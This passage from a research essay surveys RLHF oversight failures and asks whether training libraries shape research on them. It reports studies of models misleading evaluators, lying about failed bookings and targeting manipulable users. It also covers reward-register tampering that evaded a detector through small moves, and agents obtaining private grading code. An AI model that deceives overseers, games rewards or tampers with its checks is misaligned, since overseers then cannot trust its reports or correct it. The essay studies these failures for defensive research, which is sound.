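The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Their programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, so they were not getting lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers improved and the remaining wrong ones misled people far less often.

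The samples are small, especially for programming. The error rate rose for nine of the ten programmers, and the p-value of 0.049 is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. The reading results are stronger evidence, with p-values of 0.003. The approval rates for wrong answers use only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If there were 100 of these, a rate of 65% would have a margin of error of about nine points, much smaller than the 24-point increase.

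A more serious objection concerns the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and experiments. They concluded that much of the result may be due to "major bugs" that made the setup unrealistic and easy for the policy to exploit. When they corrected these problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

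In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online discussion of the critique, one reader reports that Wen replied by defending the setup as realistic. Another reader asked an AI model to search the original code, and it reported truncated inputs, but the reader had not checked this. If the model being trained received only part of a passage, it often couldn't have known the right answer, and arguing persuasively would have been its best way to earn a reward.

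The evaluators approved more wrong answers from the trained models, and bugs in the training code don't change that. A policy can therefore become better at fooling people who are short of time. The critique casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces such a policy by accident, though the critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern after RLHF. More than 80% of answers received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *RLHS* (2025) proposes a remedy called hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator judges an answer after seeing its simulated consequences.

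### Simulated users who can be manipulated

More time would not help if the overseer prefers the harmful answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Most of the work used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been safety-trained. In most settings, another copy of the model played the user.

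They built four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users want to do something harmful and reward encouragement.
- In the booking setting, the booking tool fails, but the user can't see this.
- In the advice setting, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rate the rest of the conversation higher if they do.
- In the politics setting, users reward agreement.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training in all four. The booking assistant told users that a failed booking had succeeded, much like the installer that hides its errors. It also learned to talk users out of booking.

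In the next experiment, only some users in the therapy setting were manipulable. Their background text suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users appeared independent. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else proper advice. It still learned to do this when the text did not describe the manipulable users as gullible.

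Such targeting is hard to find in a random sample. If 2% of users are manipulable and a model behaves harmfully with 90% of them and nobody else, 1.8% of conversations are harmful. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 40% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the targeting either, because the 2% model scored the same as the original.

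Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- Mixing in safety data did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.
- Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then steered users away from booking more often, which is harder to notice.

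Williams and colleagues admit that their advice setting is unrealistic and that feedback from their simulated users doesn't represent most people. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough to produce harmful behavior, and that repeatedly releasing harmful models to real people would be expensive and perhaps unethical. They also cite the experiments by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but the critique of those experiments has weakened that support. Carroll, who co-led the study of simulated users, also helped write the critique.

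*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that real users gave to conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Users rated conversations that had the potential to disempower them more favorably than average. These ratings don't show that the users were manipulated into giving them, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. But a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favor this kind of conversation.

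### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

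OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests before release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users and finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the flattery problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

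The user trial wasn't an independent check, because one of its measures, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was also part of the training reward. If the model had learned to win approval in the wrong way, that would have counted as success in the trial. The expert testers used a different standard, and OpenAI later said it should have paid closer attention to them.

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Neither account shows how much the ratings contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The episode is still good evidence that releasing a model can turn out to be a mistake within days, even if real users liked it in testing.

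### Tampering with the judgment itself

A policy can influence overseers through what they read, but it might also interfere with the equipment that records or delivers their judgment. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *REALab* that ordinary simulators can't show this interference. A simulated robot can push blocks around, but none of its actions can reach the variable that stores its reward, so the experiment will never reveal an algorithm's incentive to tamper, however strong it is. They call the premise that agents can't tamper with feedback the "secure feedback assumption".

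They replace D̃ = D with a *corruption function*, c:

D̃ = c(S, K, D)

S is the state of the world after the agent's action, K is the question put to the overseer, and D is the true answer. The agent's actions affect S, so they can also affect what the agent receives.

REALab, DeepMind's test platform, applies this idea in a 3D world where an agent collects apples. It stores the reward in a *register* made of two blocks, and the distance between them is the number the agent receives. If the base block is at position 0 and the agent earns 1 point, the program puts the second block at position 1, and the agent reads 1. If the agent first drags the base block to −30, the program still puts the second block at 1, because it measures from the base block's original position. The agent then reads 31, and every later reward will also be 30 too high.

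A separate record of the true reward lets researchers measure both the agent's real performance and the amount of tampering. Both would be harder to measure in real life.

Kumar and colleagues built REALab on an internal simulator and hoped that other researchers would adapt the idea to their own simulators. They note that agents can collect apples without touching a register, whereas a personal assistant deals with its overseer constantly. In some experiments, the researchers therefore had to move the registers closer before the agents discovered tampering. They also note that each register holds only one number, which is too little for some kinds of feedback. Because of these limitations, they regard REALab as an incomplete test. An algorithm that fails it should cause alarm, but one that passes may still tamper in the real world.

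### Judging an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a remedy in REALab. The overseer gives each action an approval score that accounts for its later consequences, and the agent maximizes the approval of its next action only. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, asks the overseer about the other, and trains only on that answer.

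Suppose that collecting an apple deserves an approval of 1 and pushing the register deserves 0, but pushing adds 10 to whatever the agent reads. The agent chooses each action half the time. If it asks about the action it takes, it reads 1 for the apple and 10 for the push, so it learns to push. With decoupling, the extra 10 appears half the time whichever action the agent asks about. The average readings are then 6 for the apple and 5 for the push, which preserves the difference of 1 in the approval they deserve.

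Uesato and colleagues proved that this works in general if tampering shifts the answers to all questions by the same amount. They then tested it with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and with policy gradients, the family of algorithms that includes PPO.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
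| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with the reward out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the registers when it has nothing to gain. Decoupled policy gradients matched this rate. Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval alone, because an agent that looks only one action ahead has no reason to seek out a register. Decoupling then lowered the rate by another 12 to 14 percentage points.

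Penalizing an agent for detected tampering can teach it to evade the detector. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Each result is an average of only two training runs. Except for standard reinforcement learning, the tampering rates differed by less than three percentage points between runs, so the gaps in the table are probably real. A network that had learned the task from the true reward, rather than a person, supplied the approval scores. A human overseer would find it harder to judge actions that nobody carried out.

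The proof also fails when an action raises the overseer's approval of that action but not of others, as persuasion often does. An assistant that convinces its user that a game is worth playing raises the user's approval of recommending that game, but probably not of recommending a walk. A chatbot's answer is an even clearer case, since the overseer has to read it to judge it. Decoupling would therefore have done little to help the evaluators who had three minutes to spot a false argument.

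*MONA* (2025) trains an agent to optimize only one step ahead. The agent maximizes the immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much each action helps with the rest of the task, so it has no incentive to set up a multi-step exploit that the overseer doesn't understand. It can still exploit a mistake in the overseer's judgment of a single step, but the paper argues that this is easier to address.

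In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code, so the problem is no longer limited to simulated worlds.

### New interfaces or new experiments?

Researchers can reproduce most of these failures with existing libraries, but some of the remedies require changes to the trainer.

| Experiment or remedy | What has to change | Does it fit a standard reward function? |
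|---|---|---|
| Hide some of the policy's actions from the judge | The text that the judge receives | Yes |
| Test judges who have little time | The study with people, after training | Yes |
| Simulate users who react during a conversation | The environment | Only if the environment handles the conversation |
| Let the policy reach its own reward | The environment | Yes |
| Train the reward model on what the overseer saw | The reward model's training data | Not applicable, because this happens earlier |
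| Approve each step (MONA) | The trainer | No, if the function returns one number per completion |
| Judge an action that the agent did not take | The trainer | No |

Hiding a policy's actions from the overseer may take only a few lines of code. If a completion includes tool calls, a TRL reward function can delete them before passing the text to a judge. In the imitation library, a researcher could write a gatherer that ignores the true rewards and uses only part of each clip. The reward model would need the same filter during training, or it would learn from details the overseer never saw.

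A language-model version of REALab could also use an ordinary reward function. The environment would store the score in a file that the policy can edit, and the function would return whatever number the file contained. A second copy, which the policy can't access, would record the true score. The experiment should be isolated from other systems because it deliberately rewards tampering.

Decoupled approval is harder to add. For a model that uses tools, the trainer would have to generate two actions at each step, carry out one, and update the policy using only the other, which the overseer evaluates. TRL's reward function receives completions only when they are finished, after the policy has acted.

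Better interfaces wouldn't solve the problems of small samples and artificial users. Wen and colleagues used an existing library for training, but their human study took 150 hours. Repeating the study with a corrected training setup would require new judgments, because the evaluators' answers apply only to the models they saw.

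## Whether the software steers the research

A few lines of code can hide part of a policy's behavior from its judge, yet the simulated teachers in imitation and B-Pref always see the true rewards. It is tempting to blame the software when researchers leave such assumptions alone. But the argument combines three claims:

- Software makes some experiments cheaper than others.
- Researchers choose those experiments because they are cheaper.
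- Other questions get less attention as a result.

It is easy to show that software makes some experiments less work than others. A user of B-Pref can change a simulated teacher's error rate by editing one number, but has to write and check new code to simulate a teacher who gets tired. It is harder to show that this affects which experiments researchers choose, because they might have chosen the easier ones anyway. Showing that it leads them to neglect other questions is hardest, because the evidence would have to be about studies that nobody ran.

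### Theories and a measured case

The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied how biologists in the 1980s came to adopt the theory that certain genes cause cancer. She argued that it spread as a *standardized package*, a theory combined with a standard set of laboratory techniques. Many laboratories could adopt the package and use it to turn a vague problem into one they could solve. The Bradley–Terry model and a set of ready-made simulated teachers might work the same way in preference learning.

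In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the related argument that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Neural networks, for example, did badly for decades partly because researchers lacked suitable processors.

In *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, Langenkamp and Yue (2022) used interviews to study open software. They found that releasing machine-learning software openly helped create standards, which made tools work together and attracted more users. Interviews can reveal how people think their tools affect them, but not how large the effect is.

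In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) searched the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and two of its close relatives. They then checked whether each paper actually used or studied one of these models. The number of such papers more than tripled from 2019 to 2021, when it reached 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

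This growth fits the idea that available tools attract research. But BERT also saved researchers a lot of money, because training even a medium-sized version could cost too much for an academic project. The count doesn't show what the researchers would have studied without BERT, or which topics they studied less because of it. BERT is a trained model, so the case is only indirectly relevant to software libraries.

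The same paper has evidence that cost affects who works on which topics. Across the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, a 10% rise in computing terms in abstracts went with a 1.73% fall in the proportion of papers by purely academic teams. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if academics moved away from topics they couldn't afford.

### What later papers took from B-Pref

Christiano and colleagues had already used a simulated teacher in 2017, so B-Pref can't have started the practice. It contributed a set of adjustable errors. If the software steers research, later papers should vary those errors more than other kinds.

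The software clearly steers some research. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed RIME, an algorithm that ignores labels that are implausible under the reward model and reverses the most implausible ones. They tested it with B-Pref's Mistake teacher at five error rates, up to 30%, and then with the Oracle, Skip, Equal and Myopic teachers. Averaged over the five error rates, RIME pressed a button successfully in 86% of attempts, compared with 50% for PEBBLE. The two did equally well on a running task.

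Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, created 100 scripted annotators for each task by drawing B-Pref's settings at random:

| Setting | Values for the 100 annotators |
|---|---|
| Rationality, β | 1, 5 or infinity |
| Discount factor, γ | Between 0.8 and 1 |
| Chance of a slip, ε | Between 0 and 20% |
| Threshold for a tie | Between 0 and 0.2 |

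All 100 annotators calculate their preferences from the same true reward, so they differ only in how they make mistakes. Xue and colleagues wanted to handle crowds whose labels can be inconsistent or even adversarial, but an annotator who deliberately gave wrong answers would have a slip rate near 100%, and none of these exceeds 20%.

Crowd size may also matter less than it seems. The training data contain the two clips and the label, but not the annotator's identity. If the program picks a new annotator at random for each question, the learner can't distinguish 100 annotators from one whose settings change with every question. Real crowds differ because one person may consistently prefer speed and another safety.

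Researchers have continued to vary the error rate. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that its method stayed stable as label errors rose from 0 to 20%, while competing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on some datasets. It also cites a disagreement rate of about 25% among human labelers, which is above the tested range.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to judge a simulated robot's backflips. The students disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward in nearly 40% of comparisons, well above the highest simulated error rate. The robot still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of their labels.

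That success is surprising if the disagreements were random mistakes. In the simulated tests, RIME's average return on a walking task fell from 909 to 493 as the error rate rose from 10% to 30% with the same number of labels. Perhaps the students made most of their mistakes on close pairs, or consistently valued something the formula missed. Cheng and colleagues say the difference between B-Pref's errors and real human errors needs more study.

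B-Pref may have focused researchers on random mistakes, but it also drew their attention to mistakes in general. Both *RIME* and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* cite its finding that performance can suffer badly when 10% of labels are wrong. Researchers who used only a perfect teacher before B-Pref would not have seen this.

Other researchers have replaced the teacher's rules instead of adjusting its settings. Knox and colleagues generated preferences from regret as well as from total reward, to find out how well each model would work if people followed it perfectly. The regret model did better at every dataset size, with and without noise. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) used rewards that depend on earlier events in a clip, because a person who watches a whole clip knows more than its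 current state shows. B-Pref has no setting for regret-based preferences or for rewards that depend on earlier events.

### The reasons researchers give

Lee and colleagues considered using real people "prohibitive" for B-Pref because they wanted to test algorithms quickly. Early and colleagues write that "running experiments with people is costly". *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes generating preferences automatically "to enhance scalability and reproducibility".

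Measurement is another common reason for using simulated feedback. Cheng and colleagues used a scripted teacher "to ensure a systematic and fair evaluation". Xue and colleagues explain that, because the annotators' preferences come from the true reward, "we can quantitatively evaluate the method". *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to generate labels for "controlled experimental datasets".

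None of these reasons is that a library included a scripted teacher. This is only weak evidence that the software doesn't steer the research, because researchers seldom give convenience as a reason and may not notice its influence. Two of the papers also appeal to custom. Early and colleagues call synthetic labels "the standard" approach, and Cheng and colleagues note that earlier papers used scripted teachers too. Software can keep a custom going, since anyone who copies the code from an earlier paper also copies its overseer.

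The savings in labeling time are real. For a hammering task with 30% errors, Cheng and colleagues tested five preference-learning algorithms with ten runs each, using 80,000 comparisons per run. At the 2017 contractors' pace, people would need about 3,300 to 5,600 hours to label the comparisons for this one task and error rate.

Even a small human study takes more time than the labeling alone. Muslimani and Taylor's *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests SDP, a method that first trains a reward model to rate random behavior as bad. The paper describes nine simulated tasks but only two with people, chosen because they needed few preferences.

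Each participant gave 80 or 96 preferences in a session of 60 to 90 minutes, which also included instructions and practice. That is roughly 40 to 70 seconds per preference, compared with the three to five seconds contractors took in 2017. The choice of tasks is also direct evidence that cost affects which experiments researchers run.

Human studies may also need ethics approval. An ethics committee approved the SDP study, and *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes approval by a university board, with steps to protect privacy and obtain informed consent. A scripted teacher needs none of this, so ethics review could discourage human studies, although it is not among the reasons quoted above.

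Some researchers may think that simulation is good enough. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were typically only slightly less effective than synthetic ones for simulated robots, though one of the researchers gave the human feedback for two of those tasks because time was short. In the SDP study, the new method did about equally well with human and simulated teachers on one of the two tasks. A researcher could reasonably conclude from such results that experiments don't need human participants.

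Other results point the other way. From experiments with human and scripted labels, Kim and colleagues concluded that scripted teachers can produce misleading results, and they called for a new benchmark. They still labeled the clips themselves, partly because training other people would take substantial effort. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found in an eight-person study that people, unlike the simulated raters, often gave different ratings to behavior with similar true rewards.

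### How many studies use real people?

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and report that fewer than half tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. Only 41% of the papers that did, or about nine, included non-experts. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* calls the shortage of human testing "alarming".

The headline figure is sensitive to small corrections because the published list is almost evenly split, with 22 papers that had outside participants and 23 that did not. A 2023 paper by Metcalf and colleagues appears in both groups. *RIME* is listed as having no outside participants, although five students provided labels for it. If we count the Metcalf paper only in the first group and move *RIME* there, 23 of 44 papers, or 52%, had outside participants.

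The same list allows a rough test of whether B-Pref drew researchers away from studies with real people. If it did, those studies should have become less common after B-Pref's release in November 2021.

| Publication year | Papers with outside participants, as listed | After the two corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 or earlier | 5 of 9 (56%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| 2022 to 2024 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 18 of 35 (51%) |

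There is no clear decline, but nine early papers are too few to rule one out. The table also can't show whether human studies would have become more common without B-Pref.

PEBBLE and three well-known extensions of it, RUNE, SURF and MRN, fit the software explanation better, since none of them used outside participants. B-Pref includes an implementation of PEBBLE, so anyone who started from that code already had a scripted teacher. But these papers mostly aimed to learn more from fewer labels, and a scripted teacher suits that aim. SDP also builds on PEBBLE, yet its developers tested it with 16 people.

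The survey isn't a random sample either. Muslimani and Taylor found papers by searching Google and by checking which ones cited popular work, including PEBBLE, so papers that build on PEBBLE may be overrepresented. The list also omits Uni-RLHF, which used about 100 crowdworkers.

Human studies also vary greatly in size. The 18 listed papers that give a number report between 4 and 143 participants, with a median of 19. Counting these studies equally hides much of the difference in how well researchers tested their methods.

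Muslimani and Taylor excluded language models, so their count doesn't cover the main users of TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. A similar count for language models would need more than two categories, because a single paper might train on a file of old human labels, use an LLM judge during training and use new human raters for the final test.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), a review of robotics, screened 199 records and included 20 papers. Besides using real people, the papers had to meet other conditions, such as measuring effects on both the robot and the human, so the 10% included is not an estimate of how much of the field uses real people.

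All 20 papers involved real participants, but only eight counted the pieces of feedback they collected, two measured whether the feedback was correct, and one examined its timing. Simulated teachers therefore can't be the whole reason these questions received so little attention, though the researchers may have used other software that determined when to ask for feedback.

In a virtual reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, a robot moved around near participants, who gave feedback either when the system prompted them or whenever they chose. Volunteered feedback matched how safe participants felt better than prompted feedback did. In imitation and B-Pref, the program always sets the timing of feedback requests, so a researcher would have to change the loop to repeat this comparison.

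### Problems without a setting

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) lists ways in which human feedback can fail. The table compares some of these failures with what users can vary in the main libraries without writing their own overseer.

| Problem | Available settings |
|---|---|
| People make simple mistakes | Randomness in imitation; randomness, slips and short-sightedness in B-Pref |
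| People see only part of the behavior | None |
| The task is too hard for people to judge | None |
| The policy misleads people | None |
| Raters are unrepresentative or have harmful biases | None |
| A rater poisons the data | One error rate for the whole dataset in TRL's DPO loss |
| Better feedback costs more | The number of comparisons, but not their price or quality |
| Each type of feedback has limits | Comparisons or scores, depending on the library |

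The software has by far the most settings for simple mistakes, and *RIME* and the experiment with 100 annotators also studied simple mistakes. So far, this fits the claim that the software influences what researchers study.

But researchers have also studied overseers who see only part of the behavior, policies that mislead people, and raters who disagree, even though the libraries have no setting for any of these. So the strongest version of the neglect claim, that researchers don't study what the libraries leave out, is false.

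Software could still influence research in a more modest way. Researchers who have to build their own setup may run fewer or smaller experiments, and they have more opportunities to make mistakes. Lang and colleagues, for instance, used very small environments, and critics blamed bugs for much of the effect that Wen and colleagues reported. A well-tested public version of such an experiment could have made the results easier to trust, even if it had not led to more papers.

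### When researchers ignore the software

TRL's judge classes are a counterexample, because they made a kind of oversight easier to program but people mostly didn't use them. Hugging Face introduced the classes to give different ways of evaluating a model's output a common form. It now says the design was "never really used", because it didn't match how people evaluated models and added complexity without a benefit. The classes are still in TRL, mostly as a leftover.

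So adding a feature doesn't guarantee that researchers will use it. But the example doesn't show that software has no influence, because the judge classes were a poor fit and users could already call an LLM judge from an ordinary reward function. A tool is more likely to affect research if it removes an obstacle.

Hugging Face describes TRL as following the field from reward models to DPO and then to verifiers. The company says a design built around the original reward model would have become obsolete twice. In this account, researchers change their methods first and the library adapts.

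In language model research, the strongest rival explanation may be the shift to tasks that a verifier can check. Researchers who make this shift have less reason to study slow or inconsistent human overseers, whatever their software library allows.

Demand also determines which methods get long-term support. TRL has a stable part, where Hugging Face promises not to break users' code without warning, and an experimental part without that promise. A method moves to the stable part if enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. The stable trainers include DPO, GRPO and reward modeling.

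This rule can make an early advantage last. A method with few users stays experimental, so its interface may change at any time, which may discourage new users. A method can also qualify by being easy to maintain, and it is easier to maintain if it closely resembles existing ones. Hugging Face keeps much of the code for GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm, identical for this reason. A trainer that waits for people would need queues, deadlines and stored questions, so it would probably take more work to maintain and need more users to justify that work.

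A library's defaults can also affect people who don't use it directly. Unsloth and Axolotl, which have thousands of users between them, build on TRL, and Hugging Face says that a changed default in TRL immediately affected both projects. If a TRL default treats a missing judgment as zero, people who have never read TRL's code may train models that way.

Warnings could steer researchers too. Hugging Face plans automatic messages that suggest how to fix a training run. In one example, when the scores within a group are almost identical, the message suggests changing the reward function so that they vary more. This is sensible if the reward function is broken. But an honest overseer may find all the answers equally good, and a researcher who followed the advice would replace that overseer with one who exaggerates small differences.

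### How to tell the explanations apart

Cost, ethics review, reproducibility, verifiable tasks and software can all make simulated overseers more common. They predict different changes, however.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is important |
|---|---|
| Software | Work on an oversight problem grows after a library adds support for it, mainly among that library's users |
| Cost of labels | Human studies grow when labels get cheaper, whichever library researchers use |
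| Ethics review | Human studies are more common where approval is quick |
| Reproducibility | Researchers switch from scripted teachers to saved human labels when good files are available |
| Verifiable tasks | Work on human judgment shrinks where verifiers work well but continues elsewhere |

Saved human labels offer a partial test of whether the software steers the research. If reproducibility and cost were the only obstacles to using human feedback, we would expect researchers to prefer saved labels to scripted teachers wherever the experiment allows it. The test is partial because saved labels can't be used in experiments that need judgments of new behavior during training.

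The release of a new feature could provide a better test. Suppose that one library adds support for late human answers and another doesn't. In the two years before the release, users of the first library publish 4 papers on slow overseers, and in the two years after it they publish 12. Users of the second library publish 5 and then 9. The difference in growth is

(12 − 4) − (9 − 5) = 4

so the feature might account for four papers. The other four would reflect growing interest in the subject, which affected both groups.

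This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount. That may be wrong because maintainers often add what users already want, as TRL's history shows. A researcher should check whether the first group had begun publishing more papers before the release. It would also help to separate people who already used the library from those who joined because of the new feature.

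Public code contains much of the data for such a study. In *The Invisible Hand of AI Libraries Shaping Open Source Projects and Communities*, Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2026) plan to analyze up to 157,700 software projects, using dependency lists to find those that rely on AI libraries. They want to know how the libraries affect collaboration and code quality, not how they affect research topics. But someone could link similar records to published papers and note which overseer each experiment used.

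AI coding tools offer another way to test whether the software steers the research. They make it much easier to write a new simulated teacher or a labeling page, but they don't shorten ethics review or help people read faster. If missing features were the main obstacle, unusual simulated overseers should now become much more common. Studies with real people should increase less, because programming is only part of the work they require.

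A direct experiment would be simpler still. Researchers could ask 100 graduate students to propose experiments on the same question about unreliable overseers, and randomly assign each student one of two code templates. One template would include only an adjustable error rate, and the other would also include delays, refusals and a partial view of the behavior. If both groups proposed the same mix of experiments, the template probably wouldn't matter much. If students with the larger template proposed studying delays and refusals far more often, the software would be the likely cause, because the templates were assigned at random.
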